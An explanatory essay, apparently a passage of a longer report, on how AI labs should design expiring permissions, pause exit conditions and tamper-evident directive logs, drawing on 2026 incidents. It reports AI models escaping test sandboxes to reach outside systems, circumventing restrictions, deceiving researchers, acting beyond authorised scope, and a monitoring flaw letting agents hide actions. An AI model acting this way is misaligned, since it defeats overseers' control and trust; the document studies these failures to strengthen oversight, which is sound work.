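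This made the check nearly useless against a determined thief, because someone who can place a fake bank between a customer and the real one can usually also block the request to the authority. The check would then fail silently during an attack, when it was needed. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared it to a seat belt that snaps when the car crashes, and Google's Chrome largely replaced these checks with a short list of important revocations, delivered to the browser in advance.

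The industry also shortened the life of certificates. Around 2012 they could last five years, and from September 2020 no more than 398 days. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to reduce the maximum in stages. It fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. If a thief is equally likely to steal a key on any day and nobody can revoke the certificate, the thief can use the certificate for half its life on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and about 24 days for a 47-day one. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, offers certificates that last about six days, for which the average is about three days.

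A drawback of short lifetimes is that somebody has to keep renewing the certificates, in practice with software. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network equipment left millions of O2 customers in Britain without mobile data for most of a day. In May 2019 Mozilla failed to renew a certificate that its Firefox browser used to check add-ons, and Firefox disabled nearly all of them. The expiry also removed a protection, because the disabled add-ons included NoScript, which the privacy browser Tor used to block dangerous scripts.

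### Expiring permissions and lasting restrictions

A lab should decide in advance what happens if nobody acts or a message gets lost.

| Directive | What happens if nobody acts | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Permission with an end date | Access stops | The customer, immediately |
| Permission without an end date | Access continues, even if the lab has withdrawn it and the message got lost | Perhaps nobody |
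| Restriction with an end date | Protection stops | Perhaps nobody until someone misuses the model |
| Restriction with a review date | Protection continues | The customers it affects |

Permissions to do something risky should therefore expire unless the lab renews them, and safety restrictions should stay in force until someone lifts them. If Friday's restriction had been set to expire at ten on Monday, it would have ended even if the filter wasn't ready.

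The reseller's permission to offer the coding tools could last an hour, and its software could renew it every twenty minutes. If the lab withdraws permission, the tools shut off within an hour even if the reseller never gets the message. If the lab's renewal service breaks, customers notice nothing for at least forty minutes, and then the reseller starts to lose the tools. A longer permission would make such failures less disruptive but would slow withdrawals. The arrangement depends on the reseller's software enforcing the time limit, so the lab should test that.

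A restriction without an end date can outlast its purpose. Hospitals that use the model to check their own software could then remain without access because nobody remembered to review the restriction. Each restriction should have a review date, on which a named person lifts, changes or confirms it in writing. If that person misses the date, the decision should pass to someone more senior, and the restriction should stay in force in the meantime.

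The argument for letting a government's emergency halt lapse after a few days is that officials could misuse it. A lab is less likely to misuse its own safety restrictions, since it usually loses money by keeping them.

### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reversed the update.

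| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 26–27 April | Monitored it, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Had restored it for free users overnight, and expected to finish for paying users that day |

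The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night while it prepared a full rollback. The new prompt reduced much of the harm, but the underlying model still had the tendencies it had learned in training. The company took a day over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults, a sensible precaution given what happened to Knight. For some hours on Tuesday, free users had the older version while paying users were still waiting for it.

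OpenAI took longer to find the problem than to reverse the update. It had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

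OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These are reasonable responses to what went wrong before the launch, but none of them concerns the rollback. OpenAI did not set a level of complaints that would trigger a rollback, or a target for how long one should take.

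The rollback also couldn't undo anything people had done on the model's advice that weekend, such as sending an angry letter or leaving a job.

### What an AI lab can undo

How far a reversal can go depends on where the effects of the original decision have spread.

| What the decision changed | What the lab can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, such as access rules, filters or the system prompt | Change them back, often within minutes or hours | Output that customers already have |
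| A model on the lab's own servers | Restore the earlier version, in about a day in OpenAI's case | Changes that customers made to suit the newer one |
| Copies on partners' clouds | Ask each partner to make the change, then test it | Delays and differences between partners |
| Customers' systems that depend on the model | Give notice, offer both versions for a time, help with the move | The cost of rebuilding, perhaps twice |
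| Published weights | Release a safer version and ask websites to remove the old one | Every copy that someone has kept |
| Actions that AI agents have taken | Stop the agents and repair what they did where possible | Messages read, secrets disclosed, money gone |

A lab can restore a hosted model quickly only if it has kept the old version and has enough computers to run it. It should also rehearse restoring the model with its older filters and instructions. On partners' clouds, the lab depends on other companies' engineers. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, for example, it set a date for its own services but promised only to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

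Rolling back a model can disrupt customers a second time. If a company spent two weeks adapting its software to a new model and the lab then restores the old one, the software may work worse than it did before either change. The lab can avoid this by offering both models for a while, unless the new one is dangerous. In that case, the lab has to accept the disruption and should tell customers which features will stop working.

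Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, may keep acting after a lab orders them to stop. An agent that checks its permissions only at the start of a ten-hour task could continue for nearly ten hours after the lab withdraws them. Agents should check again before any action that is hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting a file.

Some of an agent's actions can only be offset by new ones. If an agent has paid the wrong supplier, the lab's customer can ask for a refund, but the supplier may refuse or be bankrupt. Database engineers call such a repair a compensating transaction. The lab needs a record of each action to attempt a repair. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, have no adequate repair.

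A release is therefore only as reversible as its least reversible effect. The invented lab can withdraw a hosted model in a day, but if that model makes payments for customers, the lab can't count on recovering that day's payments. At first, it could have the model prepare payments and a person send them. Once the checks have worked for a while, it could let the model send small payments itself.

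## Setting the conditions for ending a pause

A restriction that lasts until somebody lifts it needs a stated test for lifting it, known as an exit condition. The invented lab paused a training run because its new model had got around the limits on its internet access. The head of safety could announce that training will resume "when we are confident that it is safe", but nobody could ever show that she had kept or broken that promise. She could write this instead:

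> Training of the new model stops today, Monday 2 March. It resumes when the model has made 300 attempts to reach the internet from the repaired environment and all have failed. The attempts must include methods that the repair team has not seen. The head of infrastructure security, who does not work on this model, decides whether the environment has passed. If it has not passed by Monday 16 March, training stays stopped, and the chief executive decides in writing whether to extend the pause, order another repair or abandon the run.

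She wrote the condition on the day the pause began, before anyone knew the test results or had felt the full effects of the delay. If a team sets its pass mark after seeing the results, it can choose one it has already met.

People can also measure whether the condition is met. If one attempt in a hundred would succeed, the chance that 300 in a row fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A pass is therefore good evidence that attempts of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time, though it provides little information about kinds that nobody tried.

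The order names a judge who has no stake in the model and specifies what happens if the environment hasn't passed by the review date. Without that provision, some engineers would probably assume that training restarts on 16 March.

### Six pauses compared

OpenAI and Anthropic paused several kinds of work during 2026. Some of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

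| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Stated exit condition | Resumed | Disclosed | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | The model got around limits during internal use | Staff access to that model | None published | Several weeks before 20 July, with limited access | 20 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August training pause | The July attack on Hugging Face, and early results on Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | None published | After two weeks | 18 August | OpenAI; outside advisers helped check its account of the attack |
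| OpenAI, largest training run | The same | One planned run | More evidence that models behave as intended and that safeguards work | 28 August | Hold on 18 August, restart on 1 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September pause | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Confirm that the gap is closed, and carry out more staged attacks | 1 October | Pause on 25 September, restart on 23 October | OpenAI |
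| Anthropic, training environments | Models reached outside companies' systems during tests | Some training environments, and inessential training | None reported | Not reported | By 29 September | Not reported |
| Anthropic, November delay | Safeguards below the standard for a more capable model | Public release, and some use by staff | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Review due in January 2027 | 30 November | Anthropic; outside evaluators have access to its models |

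No company in these cases published a numerical pass mark or named the person who would judge the result. Only Anthropic's November delay had a published review date.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how the company decided that access to a paused model could resume. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and some staff had been using it under monitoring. It repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it.

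OpenAI staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no figures for either result and didn't mention setting a pass mark beforehand. It noted that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model acts partly at random. If the model behaves well in the replay, staff can't tell whether the monitor would have caught the original misbehaviour. The safeguards were also developed in response to these same failures, so a good result on them is weaker evidence than a good result on new cases.

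Still, OpenAI restored only limited access, under continued monitoring, and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. A cautious restart like this can make up for a weak test if the model stays inside the company and staff can pause it again.

### The August pause and the largest run

In July, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each job to decide whether to let it resume.

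The public learned about the slowdown in stages. On 6 August OpenAI said that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose until 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Later that month it wrote that security advisers including CrowdStrike had helped to validate its understanding of the attack, which is different from checking whether training was safe to resume.

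OpenAI's clearest exit condition that summer applied to individual jobs. A paused job involving Astra could restart once engineers had moved it to an environment that met the new security requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems. OpenAI didn't publish the full requirements, but two engineers with a copy would probably agree on whether a given job met them. Engineers moved safety research first, which minimized delays to the work needed to end the pause.

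The condition for the largest planned run was looser. OpenAI wanted smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that its models behave as their developers intend. The run restarted ten days later, on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Outsiders can't tell whether ten days was enough, because OpenAI didn't say how much more evidence it needed.

Pausing and adding safeguards was expensive for OpenAI. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delays to research.

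### September: the date, the condition and the silence

The next incident probably happened on 20 September, although a syndicated story carried by NDTV dated it to 2 September. OpenAI's own incident report gives 20 September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's October post as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The 2 September date is probably a misprint that dropped the zero.

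The 11-day figure may not apply to the whole pause, however. In a report published on 25 September, OpenAI wrote that it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. If the wider pause began that day, it lasted six days.

OpenAI promised to keep the pause until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system". Validating the repair is a reasonable test of a known fault, though OpenAI did not name anyone to judge the result. Red-teaming, which means staging attacks to find weaknesses, is a weaker condition because OpenAI could have met it even if every attack succeeded.

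In the staged attacks, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. If the condition had covered only the original gap, OpenAI could have restarted without finding them. But it chose its description of success afterwards, writing that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". That wording would still allow a route that was difficult to exploit or that set off an alarm. OpenAI could have said in September whether it would accept such a route.

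OpenAI also decided that one run would never resume, even though the training was already penalising the behaviour correctly. The company would instead start a new run with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. This was the firmest decision of the episode because no test result could reverse it.

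OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For 22 days, anyone relying on the September announcement had reason to think the pause was still in force, and a competitor might have held back its own training as a result. OpenAI could have announced the resumption in one sentence on 1 October and published the technical account later. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year, said on 22 October that they had not verified its fixes for the flaws they found.

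### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

In August, OpenAI announced changes that included a rule for stopping work when nobody yet knows whether an alarm is genuine. Software checks the model's internal activity as the model produces each word or part of a word, and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alarm is false.

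Under a more usual rule, work continues until somebody proves that something is wrong. To see the difference, suppose that OpenAI's teams receive 100 of these alarms, of which 10 are real, and that after 30 minutes they have reached these conclusions:

| What the teams can show after 30 minutes | Real breaches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The breach is real | 4 | 0 |
| The alarm is false | 0 | 60 |
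| Neither | 6 | 30 |

If the teams stop only the activities they have shown to be breaches, they stop 4 of the 10 real breaches. OpenAI's rule, under which they stop everything they can't show to be harmless, would stop the other 6 as well but would also interrupt 30 harmless activities. That rule is better here if letting one breach continue does more harm than five needless interruptions, which is almost certainly true of a breach that reaches another company's systems.

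The rule also gives researchers who want their run to continue a reason to find the evidence quickly, whereas under the usual rule a slow investigation would have suited them. They may instead be tempted to call an alarm false too soon. The word "conclusively" is meant to prevent this, but a lab should also require someone outside the research team to agree that the alarm is false, and later recheck a sample of the alarms that staff dismissed.

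The September incident was an early test of how fast OpenAI could stop a run. According to 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human reviewer received it 3 minutes later. Business Standard reports that the run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alarm. The published accounts don't give the alarm's priority. If it was the highest priority, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. Everyone who receives such an alarm should know that they have to stop the run themselves if the automatic stop fails.

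OpenAI did not describe a matching rule for restarting an activity paused this way. The natural rule would keep the same burden of proof, so the activity would stay paused until someone showed that the alarm was false or that engineers had repaired the fault.

### Anthropic's pauses and the 14-day wait

After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. A freeze like this needs an exit condition as much as a full stop does, because engineers have to know when they may change the settings again, but the newspaper doesn't mention one.

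On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its newest model by six weeks. The company had found that its classifiers for catching misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It was also limiting employees' use of the model, because without better safeguards the model was more likely to act without authorisation. Johnson reports that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

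With a review date, customers can plan ahead and Anthropic's staff know when they will have to defend their results. Amodei also said what will happen if the work falls short, which OpenAI had not done for any of its pauses. But Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. If the company already has a standard for its classifiers, it could publish the score they reached in November and the score they need. It could keep the test questions secret so that attackers don't learn from them.

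Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop later ones is much easier to check. But the 14 days can pass without anyone examining the model. The wait is worthwhile if evaluators use it to run tests they couldn't otherwise finish in time, and if Anthropic would extend it after a bad result, even on day 13. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it should also decide what would count as success, such as evaluators finding problems during the wait that they would otherwise have found too late.

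### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI dropped the launch. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks.

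The Romanian news agency Mediafax, drawing on Reuters, reports in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* that OpenAI confirmed the decision on Monday 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways and was less inclined to avoid work, but had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave no new launch date, and nothing newer has been published about the model.

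News reports differ on whether GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, shelved or abandoned. The difference matters to customers who were waiting for it, since a shelved model may come back. OpenAI named two qualities that the model lacked but didn't say how much of either it requires. If OpenAI released a similar model in the spring under another name, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had passed the test that Astra failed or an easier one.

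According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI could have used GPT-6 Astra as the standard and promised to release no successor that did worse on the same tests of honesty and authorised scope. Outside evaluators could check that promise, but it would set only a minimum, because the older model may itself be too deceptive.

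### When a team meets the letter of a condition

When a condition is precise, engineers may work only on meeting it. If the invented lab must show that its model fails to escape in 300 attempts, the repair team could block the methods it expects in the test and leave similar ones open. The team needn't be dishonest to do this, since people under pressure to finish tend to work on whatever the test will measure.

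A team can also pass a test by repeating it until it gets the result it wants. If 1 in 100 attempts to escape an environment succeeds, that environment has about a 5% chance of passing the lab's test. If the team can run the test ten times without changing the environment and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. The lab should therefore record every run of the test, require a repair after each failure, and have someone outside the repair team choose new methods each time.

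These precautions make gaming harder but can't rule it out, because a finite list of tests never covers everything a model might do. That is a good reason to add human judgement to the fixed test, but not to replace the test with it, since a team that would exploit a precise condition could exploit a vague one even more easily.

### When a loose condition meets commercial pressure

At the start of a pause, a lab may not understand what went wrong, which partly excuses a loose condition for ending it. In September, OpenAI could not have listed flaws that its agents had not yet found. But a loose condition also makes it easier for whoever presses hardest for a restart to sway the decision.

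That pressure can be considerable. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that labs earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is six months, a six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of it. OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop its work if continuing posed an "unacceptable safety risk", but the amount of risk a lab considers acceptable may well rise when each week of delay costs it a great deal of money.

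Events in 2026 partly contradict this worry. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, when it had a strong commercial reason to announce a new model. Anthropic delayed a model it could have been selling. Neither company had published a precise condition that required it to do so. However, these are only the cases that became public. If commercial pressure stopped a lab from pausing at all, or ended a pause early, outsiders might never hear of it.

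The invented lab can guard against both problems by letting judgement lengthen a pause but never shorten it. If any of the 300 attempts succeeds, the head of infrastructure security cannot approve a restart, even if the sales department urgently wants one. If all 300 fail, she can still refuse if she has seen signs of a weakness that the test missed, but she then has to describe the weakness in writing and set a new test and date. This keeps the pause from continuing just because someone is uneasy.

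Sometimes the condition will be wrong, for example because the test might be impossible to run or the report that led to the pause might turn out to be false. The chief executive should be able to replace the condition, but only in a new version of the order that gives the reason and names who asked for the change. A request from the team that has just failed the test deserves more suspicion than one from the people who wrote the test.

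## Keeping a record that outsiders can check

An exit condition is of little use if the lab can rewrite it after the test. The invented lab's repaired environment has to withstand 300 attempts to reach the internet. Suppose attempt 212 gets through, and someone changes "300" to "200" in the order. Anyone who reads the order in April will see a requirement of 200 attempts, which the environment met. To catch the change, an outsider needs the order as it stood on 2 March, preserved in an append-only log.

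### What to write down

The table lists the fields of a directive record, the question an auditor can answer with each one, and what the lab could have entered for Friday's restriction on the coding tools.

| Field | Audit question | Friday's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number and version | Which order is this, and which text of it? | Directive 41, version 1 |
| Issuer | Who decided? | The head of safety |
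| Authority | Was she allowed to? | The safety policy's clause on emergency restrictions |
| Instruction and scope | What had to change, and for whom? | Coding tools for vetted customers only, on the lab's servers and the reseller's |
| Requests | Who asked for it? | The engineer who found the problem |
| Reasons | Why this order and not another? | Unvetted customers are getting attack code, and no filter is ready |
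| Evidence | What did she know at the time? | The test results she read at six |
| Times | When did she give the order, and when did someone write it down? | 6.00 pm and 6.15 pm |
| End | What would end it, and when will someone review it? | A filter that blocks every attack request on file; Monday at ten |
| Replaces | What rule applied before? | The limit of one hour a day |

Nobody knew at 6.15 that the engineer would finish at 6.40 and the reseller at nine, so those times and the acknowledgements go into later entries that cite Directive 41. The time of writing matters because reasons added on Monday are poor evidence of what the head of safety thought on Friday. Reasons added after the decision were one of the weaknesses Judge Lin found in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

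When the head of safety lifts the restriction, the lab adds version 2 as a new entry that names version 1, the entry from Friday. If she instead changed "in force" to "lifted" in Friday's entry, nobody could later tell from the record which rule applied on Saturday, when the lab closed a customer's account for breaking the restriction. Even a typing error needs a new entry to correct it. Entries can link only to earlier ones, because adding "replaced by version 2" to Friday's entry would be an edit. The lab's website can use these links to show readers of version 1 that version 2 replaced it.

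### From a hash to a chain

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, the most widely used, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

If the lab publishes the hash of Friday's entry on Friday evening, anyone who receives the entry later can compute its hash and compare the two. To protect the order of the entries as well, the lab can chain them by putting the hash of each entry into the next one. If someone alters the third entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the fourth. Correcting that copy changes the fourth entry's hash, and so on up to the latest entry, so an outsider who kept only the latest hash will notice.

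The drawback is that an outsider who wants to connect the third entry to the latest hash needs at least one hash for every entry in between. With a million entries, that comes to about 32 megabytes.

### Eight directives in a tree

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a more efficient method in 1979. A computer hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, called the root, is left. The lab publishes the root.

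Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example gives each entry a three-digit hash. The combined hash of two entries is the last three digits of 3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right hash. The first two directives have the hashes 412 and 385, which give 1,236 + 2,695 = 3,931, so their combined hash is 931.

| Level | Original log | After someone alters the third directive |
|---|---|---|
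| Root | 631 | **926** |
| Halves | 598, 691 | **363**, 691 |
| Pairs | 931, 115, 812, 465 | 931, **510**, 812, 465 |
| Directives | 412, 385, 730, 275, 951, 137, 604, 379 | 412, 385, **195**, 275, 951, 137, 604, 379 |

The alteration changes one number at each level, including the root, so anyone who saved 631 can tell that something is wrong.

Now suppose an auditor wants to check the original third directive without reading the others. The lab gives her its text and three hashes:

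- 275, for the fourth directive
- 931, for the first and second together
- 691, for the fifth to the eighth together

She computes 730 from the text herself. Combining 730 with 275 gives 115, combining 931 with 115 gives 598, and combining 598 with 691 gives 631, the published root. If the lab had sent her the altered text, she would have started from 195 and ended at 926.

Anyone could cheat this toy rule by working out by hand other numbers that lead to 631, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs only one more hash, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

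### A log that changes, or that has two versions

The lab could still alter an entry, rebuild the whole tree around it, publish the new root and claim that the root changed because it had added directives. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for an untrusted operator. Auditors can demand proof that an entry is still in the log, as well as a consistency proof, which shows that the current log agrees with an earlier one.

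Say the auditor saved the root, 598, when the log held four directives. The log now holds eight, and the published root is 631. The lab sends her 691, the hash of the four new directives. She combines 598 with 691 and gets 631, which matches the published root, so the first four directives are unchanged. If someone had altered the third directive in the meantime, the published root would be 926, and with a real hash function the lab could not find a number that combines with 598 to give 926. The proof takes a few more hashes when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree.

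Speed is not a problem for a lab that issues a few directives a day. Even in 2009, Crosby and Wallach measured speeds of more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second.

Neither kind of proof helps if the lab keeps two logs and shows the regulator one with the root 631 and customers another with the root 926, because each log would produce valid proofs. The regulator and customers would have to compare roots to discover this, and the usual way to arrange that is to appoint witnesses. A witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the lab provides a valid consistency proof. Readers then reject any root without enough signatures. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, any two groups of four have at least three members in common, so the lab would need three dishonest witnesses to get both logs signed. If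 readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. Witnesses never need to see the directives, so a university or even a competitor could do the job.

The largest system of this kind records web certificates. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which anyone can look for certificates issued in their name. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the standard as RFC 6962 in 2013 and a second version, RFC 9162, in 2021. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that the system uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe. In 2015 Google found a certificate in the logs that Symantec had issued for Google's site as a test, without permission.

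Errors in these logs are also hard to repair. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, left an entry in one of DigiCert's logs that no longer matched the signed root. The company couldn't correct it without breaking the proofs, so the log had to stop taking new certificates. A lab should therefore keep good backups and plan how it would close a damaged log and start another.

### What a log can't show

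A matching hash shows that nobody has altered an entry, but the entry may have been false when it was written. If the head of safety writes that the new filter stopped all 400 attack requests when it stopped only 380, the false figure stays in the log permanently. That has some value, since she can't later claim to have written 380.

A log also cannot reveal an order that nobody entered. The disputed ultimatum to Anthropic in June 2026, if it was made, came by telephone. Crosby and Wallach assume that the people who submit entries are honest, and their design protects only entries made before the log's operator became dishonest. In a lab, those people may well be the operator's colleagues.

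The best remedy is to require a log entry before anyone can act. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have refused new certificates that come without signed promises from log operators to include them. Apple publishes a log of the software on the servers that run its larger AI models, and an iPhone won't send a request to a server whose software isn't in that log. The invented lab could likewise set its servers to reject any change to the access settings that doesn't include the number of a logged directive. An engineer who got a spoken order would then have to log it before carrying it out. In an emergency, the lab could let the engineer act first and log the order within an hour.

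An auditor can also work backwards from the servers' list of changes, looking for the directive behind each one. A change with no recorded directive points to either a fault or an unrecorded order, and someone should explain it. This method can't find an order that changes nothing on the servers, such as telling a tester to stop looking.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI has tried a simpler kind of public record. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and had got round the company's review process. It promised to publish the system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

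GitHub was a reasonable place for xAI to publish Grok's instructions, because the software behind it stores in each saved version a hash of the previous one. The owner can still replace the history, but anyone who kept a copy can detect the change. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, readers could see that xAI had deleted an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

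But xAI then blamed the episode on other instructions, in old code that fed into the bot and had been active for 16 hours. The published file therefore didn't include everything Grok was being told. xAI was still updating the files in November 2025, but it is less clear whether they have kept pace with its models since then. Even a recent date on a file wouldn't prove that it was current, because outsiders can't compare it with what xAI's servers send to the model. The files also give the wording of the instructions but little about who ordered a change or why, which is what people most wanted to know in May.

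### Reasons that have to stay secret for a while

Friday's evidence includes the requests that produced attack code, and the lab can't publish those before the filter is ready. It can put a hash of the reasons and evidence in the public log and keep the text private. Later it gives the text to an auditor, or publishes it on a date named in the entry, and anyone with the text can check it against the hash.

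A short text can be guessed from its hash. If the secret is only the name of the customer who reported the problem, a competitor could hash the name of every likely customer until one matched. To prevent this, the lab should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and release the number with the text.

A dishonest lab could log hashes of two different reasons, one that will look good if the danger turns out to be real and one that will look good if it doesn't, and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, the lab should allow only one hash of reasons for each version of a directive and publish a list of the texts it has yet to release, with their due dates. The lab could still refuse to release a text or say the text was lost, but everyone would know it was overdue.

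This method would have helped in June 2026. If Anthropic's staff had written up the 1 pm call and published a hash of their note before the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm, the company could later have shown that it wrote its account before the dispute became public. Officials could have done the same. Even if the two notes had contradicted each other, Congress would have had two accounts written that afternoon.

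An auditor who has seen the withheld text can also tell the public whether it matters. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using a version that included five passages withheld from the public (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). In an earlier review, METR (2026) assessed how much Anthropic had withheld and whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good.

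That earlier review also covered a revised report, dated 3 March, that Anthropic had not yet published. METR expected the public text to match it in content but perhaps not in exact wording. If METR had published a hash of the version it read, readers could have checked whether Anthropic released the same text. Any change in wording would have produced a different hash, and Anthropic would have had to list the changes.

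### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone still has to judge whether the reasons in a record were good. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that AI companies increasingly need outsiders to check whether their evidence supports their claims about risk. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting such reviewers into their offices.

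From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

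The first flaw is especially bad for record-keeping. If a lab builds its log of agents' actions from its monitoring system, hidden actions never enter the log, even though every hash still matches. In October, METR made a similar point, arguing that the tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical (*Updates*, 2026).

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but the evaluators had not verified this. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The public therefore has independent evidence of the flaws but only OpenAI's word that they were fixed. A retest by the same two researchers would have checked the fixes, and the contract for the next review should include one.

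Readers can't tell how much the public summary leaves out. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, though METR could disclose that condition.

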